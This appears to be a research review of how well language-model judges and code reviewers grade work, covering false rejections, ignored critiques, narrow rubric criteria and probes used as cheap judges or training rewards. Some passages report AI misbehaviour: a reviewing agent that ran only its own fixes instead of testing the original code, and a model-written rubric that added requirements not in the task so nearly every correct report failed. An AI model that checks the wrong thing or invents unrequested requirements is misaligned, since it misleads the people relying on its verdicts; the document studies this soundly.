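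Farrag also tested a stronger model from each of two families. Under the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Asking for explanations and fixes also increased false rejections less in the stronger models.

Some of the programs labeled "correct" are defective, so these figures may not mean that stronger reviewers raise fewer false alarms. Further checks showed that 79 of the 424 programs fail on some valid input. A perfect reviewer would therefore have rejected 18.6% of them. Haiku rejected the same share, though not necessarily the same programs. Opus rejected only about 16, so it accepted at least 63 of the 79 defective ones.

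Many of those defects are obscure. In 29 programs, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the computer to store, and a sensible reviewer might accept that. Opus may have been better at recognizing code that is good enough, or it may have checked less carefully. Rescoring both models on the corrected labels would help decide between these explanations. Correcting the labels cut the six cheaper models' false rejection rate under the full prompt from 16.0% to 5.9%, so most of their apparent false alarms were about programs that really were defective.

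False alarms remain a practical problem at the corrected rate. Farrag estimates that if 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, reviewers using the full prompt would reject 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the correct ones, so more than a third of the rejections would be wrong. Acting on rejections automatically would be risky, because 29% of the proposed fixes to programs with no known defect failed the tests or did not run.

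A model's false rejection rate also varies widely between tasks. In Mahmud's chip-design test, Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of the correct modules, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a higher tier but an older generation, rejected 11.4%. The order of the output also matters. GPT-4.1's accuracy in that test rose from 70% to 86% when Mahmud had it trace the code and give its reasons before its verdict. In Jin and Chen's full prompt, the verdict comes first, so the explanation cannot inform it.

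### When a correct critique changes nothing

In the Claude and Codex experiment, the reviewer made the final decision. Many systems instead send the critique back to the writer, which may ignore it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this second setup with 4,181 competition mathematics problems. The same open model, gpt-oss-120b, played every role, so differences in the reviewer's strength can't explain the results.

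In one design, a pipeline, a planner broke down the problem, a solver answered it and a reviewer sent comments to the solver. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. In the pipeline, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% of warnings in the discussion. But a useful critique changed the next answer only 34% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 94% in the discussion. The pipeline solved 85.2% of the problems and the discussion solved 89.2%.

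Part of the difference in uptake comes from the rules, since a peer's objection blocks submission and a reviewer's comment doesn't. The discussion also used about 50% more tokens. When the solver had to acknowledge each critique, which it could do without changing its answer, useful critiques changed the answer even less often, only 17.5% of the time.

Ignoring critiques does help when the reviewer wrongly objects to a correct answer. In those cases, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, while the discussion kept it 71% of the time. Developers who make a writer more responsive to criticism therefore also need a reviewer that rarely objects to correct answers. A stronger reviewer may add little if the writer rarely changes its answer.

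### What strength, independence and running code contribute

In the Claude and Codex experiment, both models reviewed both sets of drafts, which allows a rough estimate of how much a reviewer's strength and independence each contribute. Claude, the stronger reviewer, did better whether or not it had written the drafts. Its reviews produced 6 more passing programs than Codex's on Codex's drafts, and 10 more on Claude's own drafts.

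A simple calculation suggests that strength matters more than independence when the reviewer writes the final program. If a review gains s programs when the reviewer is the stronger model rather than the weaker one, and i programs when the reviewer is a different model from the writer, then s + i = 6 and i − s = −10, so s is 8 and i is −2. With only 116 problems, −2 is effectively zero. The calculation also assumes that both effects are the same for good and bad drafts.

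Review also helps when the reviewer is no stronger than the writer. Codex's review of its own drafts produced a net gain of 15 programs, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them. Claude had less to gain from reviewing its own drafts, perhaps because it had already checked its work, like the reasoning models that Lu and colleagues studied. It spent more than twice as long as Codex on each first draft.

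An independent reviewer looks more useful when it only lists faults, since two lists can cover more errors than one and a person can discard the false alarms. Even then, the outside model has to be good. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the lightweight Gemini model did no better than a new session of the model that wrote the work.

Running code can help more than either, but only if the run tests the right thing. In a small trial, Farrag let a coding agent, Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, run Python while it reviewed 300 programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18.2%. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, rejected 16.8% of the same correct programs without running anything. According to the agent's logs, it used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it wrote its own fix and ran only that. This is probably why running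 code did not help, since a successful run of the fix could not show that the original was broken.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models review changes that GPT-5.4 had made to real software projects. Given organized but unchecked notes about possible omissions, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective changes and 62% of the acceptable ones. Given the results of the projects' official tests, it judged all 122 changes correctly, and even Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98% of the defective changes and none of the acceptable ones. Those tests also defined the correct labels, so the reviewers had in effect been given the answer. The result shows that a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence when given it.

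Producing that evidence is harder. Guo and colleagues also built a system that wrote its own tests, kept only those that failed on the original code, and sent unresolved cases to Llama-3.1-8B. It rejected 76% of the defective changes but also 66% of the acceptable ones. Of the changes that failed one of these tests, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable, barely above the 26% rate for all changes. Most of the wrong rejections came from the cases sent to the weak reviewer.

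Running code can still make a review more accurate. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole project than when it saw only the proposed change. They added both abilities at once, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the whole project.

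## What makes a criterion narrow, and what makes it easy to judge

Even Llama-3.1-8B judged code changes well when it was given official test results, because it had very little left to decide. Developers often hope for the same effect when they ask a judge about one criterion at a time instead of the whole answer. This makes the question narrower, but it can still be too hard for a weak judge.

### One requirement, one verdict

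*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that has five smaller models grade every answer, uses criteria designed to be clear, atomic, measurable and independent. An atomic criterion tests exactly one aspect of the answer, and an independent criterion's score doesn't depend on other criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts write yes/no criteria from the instruction alone, so that nobody could tailor a criterion to a particular answer.

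A narrow criterion states one requirement, can be answered only with yes or no, and can be judged without considering any other criterion. "Accurate and concise" isn't narrow, because an answer can be one without the other.

This definition limits the question but not the work needed to answer it. The four criteria below are all narrow.

| Criterion | Where the evidence is | Outside knowledge | Do people agree? | Would a reference answer help? |
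|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has exactly three bullet points | In the answer | None | Almost always | No need |
| Every claim appears in the supplied document | In the document | Little | Mostly, except about inferences | The document does this job |
| Stays in the assigned persona | In the answer and the instruction | Some | Often not | Only as an example |
| The proof is valid | In the proof, for a reader who can follow it | A great deal | Yes, among experts who have checked it | Only if the proof takes a similar route |

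A program can count bullet points. Once someone decides whether an indented sub-point counts, the program applies that rule the same way every time, so using a model judge would only add cost and errors.

Checking claims against a document is more work than it sounds. An answer with thirty claims needs thirty lookups, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The judge also has to know how closely a claim must match the source. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 answers that human annotators had judged faithful to their source passages. One check ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and about half the answers failed it. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference, and the annotators had accepted it.

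One criterion in *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is whether a model's replies fit the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. The text is short and fully visible, but the standard is unclear. Two careful readers can agree on what a reply says and still disagree about whether it is shy enough.

Proof validity is a narrow criterion with a clear standard, but it is hard to judge. One wrong step anywhere makes a proof invalid, so the judge has to follow all the mathematics. Not having to rate style or clarity doesn't make that easier.

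### What makes a verdict easy

A criterion is easier to judge when the evidence is easy to find, the judge has been given all the knowledge it needs, people agree on the verdict, and there is a reference answer to compare with.

The location of the evidence matters even for strong judges. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the work of research agents, which are models that search for information and write reports. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. Ties counted as failures, so a judge's success rate could be far below 50%. GPT-5.4 read whole records of the agents' work and detected 91% of structural faults in how the agents used their tools, but only 37% of faults in "groundedness", or how well the work rests on its evidence. The 91% is imprecise because it is based on only about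 a dozen faults.

The need for outside knowledge can depend on the answer as well as the criterion. Another of Pan and colleagues' criteria requires a list to run from the oldest publication to the newest. The judge can check this by reading the dates if the answer includes them, but otherwise has to know when each item came out.

Rao and Callison-Burch show what happens when a criterion doesn't state its standard. In one of their test sets, human raters rated essays by language learners on a scale. A rater matched the others' rating 51% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human label 14% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30%. Part of the gap comes from rounding, since nearly half of the labels were averages that fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. But on six of the seven test sets with scales, all three models also gave lower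 ratings than people did, and they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't state. The vendors' more expensive models made many of the same errors, as one would expect if neither the criterion nor the essay contained the missing information.

### What a reference answer contributes

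A reference answer can give a judge both knowledge and a standard. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. For twelve of the questions, they graded the same answers under three conditions. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

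| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by about 7% of full marks, and the judges' reasoning effort began to affect their scores again. In the main experiment, where the judges had full rubrics, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same scores as the cheaper models.

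No people graded these answers, so high reliability shows only that the judges agreed, and they could all have made the same mistake. Lin checked that a blank sheet scored zero and that the official answers scored nearly full marks. This is a weak test, because a judge that already has the official answer only needs to match the two texts. Grading a good answer that reaches the same result in a different way is harder.

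### How well judges decide single criteria

Pan and colleagues provide the most direct test of single-criterion judging, with 3,486 yes/no verdicts, each about one criterion and one answer. The criteria came from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them, and nine open models wrote the answers. The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose and labelled the cases:

1. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) judged each answer against its whole list of criteria. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
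2. The four models then judged each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy part, with their shared verdict as its label. This part has 2,034 cases.
3. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons and gave verdicts of their own. Where these two agreed, the case went into the hard part, which has 1,452 cases. The researchers dropped the rest.

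The source benchmarks contained 20,685 criteria, so only about one in six was kept. Even the easy part therefore leaves out the criteria that were not difficult.

The table gives balanced accuracy. Pan and colleagues ran some judges on only one part.

| Judge | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.6% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
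| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

On the easy part, Qwen3-8B scored within three points of GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier-generation model of the same size, scored 18 points lower than Qwen3-8B.

Judges' scores differ much more on the hard part, but some of them are misleading. o3 helped to set the labels, which favours its own score. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labelling and did nearly as well, which is better evidence that a strong model can decide these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is biased downwards, because it was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard part. On every case, at least one of the four was wrong, so they could not all score well. GPT-4o wasn't one of them, so its 56% is harder to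 attribute to how the cases were chosen.

The labels also contain errors. Two people checked a sample of 160 cases and agreed with 85% of the labels. If that sample is typical, a perfect judge would score about 85%, and a much higher score would mostly reflect agreement with the models that did the labelling.

Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 types and reported plain accuracy for four judges (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B).

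| Type of criterion | Average of the four | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with earlier turns of a conversation | 82.5% | 75.6% | 89.0% |
| Order of items | 81.3% | 61.3% | 94.7% |
| Style and tone | 81.1% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| Leaving out forbidden content | 80.9% | 71.4% | 87.8% |
| Number or length of items | 80.6% | 68.7% | 86.6% |
| Grammar and choice of language | 79.8% | 70.2% | 89.4% |
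| Including required content | 79.2% | 72.3% | 86.8% |
| Following "if … then" conditions | 78.9% | 71.8% | 84.8% |
| Format | 78.4% | 66.8% | 86.1% |
| Staying on topic | 76.9% | 72.9% | 83.5% |
| General quality | 76.4% | 72.5% | 83.2% |
| Persona | 75.6% | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| Completing the task | 74.7% | 66.3% | 86.6% |

The criteria at the bottom of the table are mostly open to interpretation, such as persona and general quality. But the averages span only about 8 points, while the best and worst judges are 15 points apart overall. The selection of cases probably hides some of the difference between types of criteria. If every model correctly counts three bullet points in an answer, that case never enters the benchmark, so only the awkward counting cases remain.

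Order was GPT-4o's worst type of criterion and gpt-oss-120b's best. Checking order is simple but takes many small steps, and a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-120b is more likely to carry them all out. The high score for style and tone calls for more caution because models supplied the labels, so a judge can score well by matching those models' judgments even where people would disagree.

### One criterion per request or the whole list

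Pan and colleagues also compared giving a judge one criterion per request with giving it the whole list at once. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, separate requests raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.9% to 77.4%. Without reasoning, the gains were similar, at 12 and 8 points.

These gains are probably too large. The benchmark includes only cases on which the four models disagreed when they judged the whole list, so it consists of failures of that method. GPT-4.1's result is affected most because it was one of the four. It scored 95.7% on the easy part with separate requests, but its own earlier verdicts, also from separate requests, had helped to define the labels for that part. On the hard part, where it had no such advantage, it gained only 4 points, compared with 5 for Qwen.

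Separate requests also brought different judges' results closer together. Three judges graded the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B to another set of instructions. When they saw the whole list of criteria and gave no reasons, the share they marked as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate requests and reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

Newer evidence suggests that the method matters less when the criteria are easy. Asgari and colleagues compared verdicts on the same check in a shorter and a longer list. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the verdicts changed, hardly more than when they ran the same rubric twice. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had all the evidence it needed in its input. Rao and Callison-Burch also reached the same main conclusions with both methods, but those conclusions concern how language models compare with decision models, not how much accuracy separate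 requests add. They note that with separate requests, the cost rises much less than the number of requests does.

### Does splitting help weak judges most?

Weak judges should probably gain the most from splitting, because they have the most trouble keeping track of several requirements. Dev, Paskov and colleagues found some support for this in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND. The models graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions, for which experts had listed between 1 and 22 required items. Each model graded either with the whole rubric in one request or with a separate request for each item, after which a program added up the results. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

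| Judge | Error with the whole rubric | Error with one item per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

When the rubric was split, the three smaller models improved and the two larger ones got slightly worse, but only Haiku's change was large compared with the margin of error. All five ended up at about the same level, between 13.6% and 15.5%, although GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric was still the most accurate.

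The pattern disappeared on a second test, where the models graded how far an AI agent had got in ordering a DNA sequence from a supplier. All five did worse when given one item per request. Perhaps the stages of an order, unlike the separate facts in the biology items, depend on one another, so a judge loses useful context when it sees them separately.

Dev and colleagues also had a model, OpenAI's o4-mini, split an existing rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program chose their weights. Errors rose for all five models on both tests of this method, one using student essays and the other using responses to harmful requests. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%, while the error of Haiku, the weak judge, rose the most, from 13.3% to 38.7%. Splitting the rubric did not help when the smaller criteria were the wrong ones. The RAND researchers recommend a single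 rubric in a single request as the default. All their models are from 2024 and early 2025, and they left out reasoning models.

A structured rubric in a single request can be harder for a weak judge than a simple instruction. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, by Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, studied models that write sentences for daily reports on oil and gas drilling. In one case, the reference sentence described a 12¼-inch tool going from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, but the generated sentence described a 12½-inch hole from 6,250 to 6,350 feet. Judges scored how well the sentences matched, using either a simple prompt or eight weighted criteria, with the main operation counting for half of the score and miscellaneous details for 6.25%.

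Models with at least 70 billion parameters followed the technical requirements well, and detailed instructions from experts helped them much more than a minimal prompt did. Smaller models lost track of numbers and terms even with the structured prompt. Benzine and colleagues argue that this prompt made the smaller models' errors worse, because a mistake on one criterion then carried a fixed weight in the total. They propose having a program combine the scores, which would remove arithmetic mistakes but not mistakes in judging the criteria.

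Wang and colleagues distinguished two ways to split a judging task. One divides the material, so the judge looks at a single step or passage instead of the whole record. The other divides the standard, so the judge scores several dimensions of quality instead of giving one overall score. Dividing the material helped both weak and strong judges. Without a rubric, it raised Qwen3-8B's detection of reasoning faults from 4% to 26%, Qwen3-32B's from 0% to 34% and GPT-5.4's from 23% to 56%. The exceptions were faults that show only in context, such as a report that drifts away from the question. In practice, a developer doesn't know in advance where the fault is and would have to pay for a judgment of every passage.

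Dividing the standard gave mixed results. The table shows detection rates when judges looked at single steps or passages.

| Judge | Report faults: no rubric → rubric | Reasoning faults: no rubric → rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 34.0% | 25.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% → 45.5% | 34.3% → 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.8% → 55.3% | 56.4% → 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 56.9% | 55.7% → 55.4% |

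The rubric helped the two stronger judges far more than the weaker ones on faults in final reports. On faults in reasoning, it made little difference to the stronger judges but hurt the weaker ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rubric is most useful to a judge strong enough to apply it. The pattern is less regular when judges read whole reports, where Qwen3-32B gained 25 points and GPT-5.4 only 6. Some of the gains may also come from arithmetic, because averages of several scores tie less often than single overall scores.

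Splitting a grading task into narrow criteria doesn't reliably help weak judges more than strong ones. It is most likely to do so when experts have written a list of separate facts and the judge checks each fact in a separate request. A long rubric in one prompt gives a weak judge more to keep track of, so a simple instruction may work better.

### How much of the standard is in the rubric

Asgari and colleagues tested whether judges seem too strict or too lenient because of the rubric, rather than because of the model, as developers tend to assume. They created 12 imaginary cloud-computing systems, each with a list of known security weaknesses, and wrote correct and flawed reports about them. A report passed only if it met every criterion. Three models of different strength (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) applied two rubrics, one written by hand and one by Opus, to the same reports.

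The three judges rejected every flawed report under both rubrics. They accepted 96–100% of the correct reports under the handwritten rubric but only 0–4% under the one Opus wrote. Opus had added requirements that were not in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Each criterion was narrow and easy to judge, and the judges applied it as written.

The choice of judge made a large difference only when the rubric left the judge to set the standard. When the models rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku accepted 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

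A judge's strength may still matter for hard criteria, such as the validity of a proof. The test provides little evidence about those, because the judges all came from one company and had the full inventory to check against. The handwritten rubric also had an advantage, because its author knew which flaws the reports contained.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with judges from several companies. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, choosing many because the worse answer looked better, and asked judges to pick the better one. GPT-4o mini was right 40% of the time without a rubric, 47% with a rubric it wrote itself and 73% with one written by human experts. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 57%, 60% and 83%. The experts' rubric helped the weaker model more, but didn't close the gap between the two. Some of the remaining errors came from judges that identified a failed requirement but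 didn't act on it. One judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still chose it for its better explanation.

When an answer must meet every criterion, adding criteria also makes good answers more likely to fail. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good answers pass. Asgari and colleagues saw this with answers written from source documents. As the number of checks rose from three to ten, the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 78% to 41%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught rose only from 93% to 95%.

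To find out which criteria are worth keeping, the researchers used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. If criteria are added to a rubric one at a time in random order, a report fails as soon as a criterion it doesn't meet is added. If the report fails n criteria, each is equally likely to be added first, so each gets a share of 1/n. A criterion's credit is the sum of its shares from flawed reports, and its blame is the sum of its shares from correct ones. If only one criterion catches a flawed report, deleting that criterion would let the report pass.

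Asgari and colleagues then had models revise rubrics without any labelled reports, and used these measures to see what changed. The models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had each been the only criterion to catch a particular flawed report, while 2 had wrongly failed a correct one.

Opus removed one criterion from nearly every rubric, calling it vague. The criterion required the report to mention every other real weakness in the inventory. Sonnet rewrote it as a closed list of the weaknesses it expected. With the original criterion, the judge caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness the rubric's author hadn't anticipated, and it wrongly failed none of the correct reports. With Sonnet's list, it caught a quarter of the 12, and with the handwritten rubric, which contained only specific checks, it caught none. The original criterion was open-ended but still easy to judge, because the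 judge could compare the report with the inventory.

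## Can a weaker judge match a stronger one on a single criterion?

When a criterion states its standard and the judge has the evidence it needs, a weaker model might apply the criterion as well as a stronger one. The answer depends on whether a developer compares the weaker model's verdicts with those of people, with verdicts known to be correct, or with those of a frontier judge (one of the most capable models available). The last comparison is the cheapest, because a developer who wants to replace an expensive judge already has its verdicts, but it can mislead because frontier judges disagree with one another.

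### Frontier judges disagree

In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 1,471 conversations in which the final reply had to meet between 1 and 20 requirements, such as keeping to a persona. Programs checked about a fifth of the requirements, and a model judge decided the rest. A reply passed only if it met every requirement. Fourteen models wrote replies, and three judges graded the same ones.

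| Judge | Average pass rate | Pass rate of the best generator | Pass rate of the worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.1% | 82.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.3% | 74.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 73.3% | 48.0% |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, ranked eleventh of the 14 models at writing replies. Yet the average score it gives as a judge falls between those given by the two frontier models, Claude and GPT-5.5. Replacing Claude with GPT-OSS as the judge would lower scores by 3.8 points, while replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 would lower them by 6.9.

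GPT-OSS disagreed with Claude and with GPT-5.5 on about 7% each of the requirements that the judges decided, while those two disagreed with each other on 5.5%. Its individual verdicts are therefore not a compromise between theirs, because a compromise would disagree with each of them less often than they disagree with each other. Its average looks moderate because its disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out.

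GPT-OSS also scored the best and worst generators only 19 points apart, compared with 25 to 27 for the other two judges. This smaller gap may mean its verdicts are noisier, since a judge's errors shrink real differences between generators, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was right. All three judges ranked the 14 generators in nearly the same order, so GPT-OSS could replace either frontier judge for ranking these models. It is a less reliable substitute when a single verdict matters.

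In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the annotation guidelines of three human-labelled benchmarks without seeing the labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with the human annotators.

### Three ways to read a verdict

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a cheap replacement for the judges that supply rewards in training, where one run can require well over 100,000 verdicts. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, so the target was another model's verdicts. Each judge received a question, an answer and one criterion. The researchers read its verdict in three ways:

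- **Generated text.** The model writes 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, with no explanation.
- **Yes/No probabilities.** Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. The verdict is yes if "Yes" is more probable than "No".
- **Probe.** As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the verdict from these numbers.

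The probe here was linear:

probability that the answer meets the criterion = σ(b + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ)

The h values are the numbers in one layer at the last word of the prompt, and σ again turns a sum into a probability. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged.

The main test had 300 science questions with two answers each, and 4,518 verdicts in all. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for finding the criteria an answer meets and the F1 score for finding those it fails. A judge therefore can't do well by ignoring failures.

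| Judge | Generated text | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Qwen3-1.7B accepted almost everything in its written verdicts. A third of all its verdicts were false acceptances and only 4% were false rejections. Together with its macro-F1, these figures imply that it caught only about a tenth of the failures. For example, one question asked how stars release energy, and one criterion required the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The answer said only that fusion turns hydrogen into helium. Qwen3-1.7B accepted this answer in its written verdict, but the probe rejected it, as GPT-4o had. In 7.8% of cases, however, the probe was wrong and the written verdict was right.

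In the table, the 1.7B probe scored 0.835, while the 8B model's written verdicts scored 0.609. But the probe was trained on about 15,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, while the 8B model had no training for the task and had to answer without reasoning first. When both models got the same treatment, the larger one led by 17 points with written verdicts and by 3 points with probes, so training removed most of the gap. A probe trained on only 100 questions still scored 0.805.

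Fine-tuning can sometimes make a probe unnecessary. On a second test, in which every rubric had six criteria in the same format, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to generate the same verdicts as GPT-4o. Its accuracy, weighted by each criterion's importance, rose from 51.8% to 90.2%, slightly above the 88.8% of the 8B model without fine-tuning. On the more varied science rubrics, the same kind of training brought it to a macro-F1 of only 0.708.

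### What the probe learned to match

The probe learned to imitate GPT-4o, including its mistakes. In an audit of 600 verdicts from the fixed-format test, a member of the research team agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's labels by weight. Most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as clarity and completeness. When GPT-5 rescored a sample of about 100 answers, its macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels was 0.853, not much higher than the probe's 0.835 on the main test. By this measure, the probe matches GPT-4o nearly as closely as a newer frontier model does, though this is stronger evidence that it imitates GPT-4o well than that it judges well.

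The source of the answers is a more serious problem. In both training and testing for the science test, half of the answers were the dataset's reference answers and half came from Qwen3-4B. Reference answers presumably meet more criteria, so the probe could raise its score just by detecting which source an answer came from.

To test the probe on unfamiliar answers, Xie and colleagues added two new answers to each question, one from Mistral-7B and one from OLMo-2-7B. The probe's macro-F1 across all four answers fell to 0.741. The probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3% of verdicts about the original two answers and 74.6% of verdicts about all four. Every answer to a question is judged on the same criteria, so the original and new answers count equally, and agreement on the new answers alone must have been about 65%. This is much worse than the combined figures suggest, although written verdicts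 from the same model did even worse.

Changing the subject caused a smaller loss. On medical rubrics, a probe trained on science scored 0.718 and one trained on medicine scored 0.782.

### The probe as a training reward

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer science questions. They used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question (here, four) and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's score came from the judge's verdicts, weighted by importance. GPT-4o then graded each trained model's answers to 100 new questions.

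| Judge that supplied the reward | Final score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, generated text | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best model. Its judging took 2.3 hours in total, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model's written verdicts. The whole training run was only 1.26 times as fast as with the 8B judge, because many verdicts ran in parallel and the rest of the training took time too. Labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

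The evidence that the 1.7B probe gives a better reward than the 8B model's written verdicts is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. The 95% intervals for their scores overlap, at 0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the written verdicts. Each judge was used to train only one model, so luck in a single run could explain the difference. GPT-4o did the final grading, which may have favoured the models trained with probes because the probes had learned to imitate its verdicts. In a blind comparison by the researchers, a person preferred the probe-trained model to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained one in 6. That confirms that training with the probe helped, but the comparison did not include the model trained on the 8B judge's verdicts.

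Surprisingly, the 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o's labels but produced the worst of the trained models. In eight groups of answers that the researchers inspected late in training, it gave every answer a reward close to 1. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so the model had almost nothing to learn from in these groups. A judge's agreement with labels on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward, even if the trained model doesn't learn to exploit it.

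### Probes tested on other labels

GPT-4o applies one fairly consistent standard, which should be easier for a probe to learn than the judgments of many different people. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes mostly on human preferences, using 50 open judges and eight sets of paired answers. The table shows average accuracy on five of the sets, including JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. They averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of each pair of answers. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

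| Test | Judges' verdicts | Probe | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (the worse answer looks better) | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
| Arena votes | 61.6% | 63.1% | 59% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 55.5% | 49% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |

Probes helped greatly on the two tests where length predicts the right answer. Only part of that gain is an artefact. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the LLMBar probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The judges' internal states therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. On the other three tests, probes were barely better or slightly worse than the judges' own verdicts.

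Across all eight sets, probes narrowed the gap between the weakest quarter of judges and the strongest from 17 points to 8. Fine-tuning the judges with the same number of labels gave mixed results. Light fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while probes raised it to 63.4%. But retraining all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe on the same judge reached 75.3%. The researchers retrained that judge with a standard recipe and didn't tune the settings, so a better recipe might have avoided the drop.

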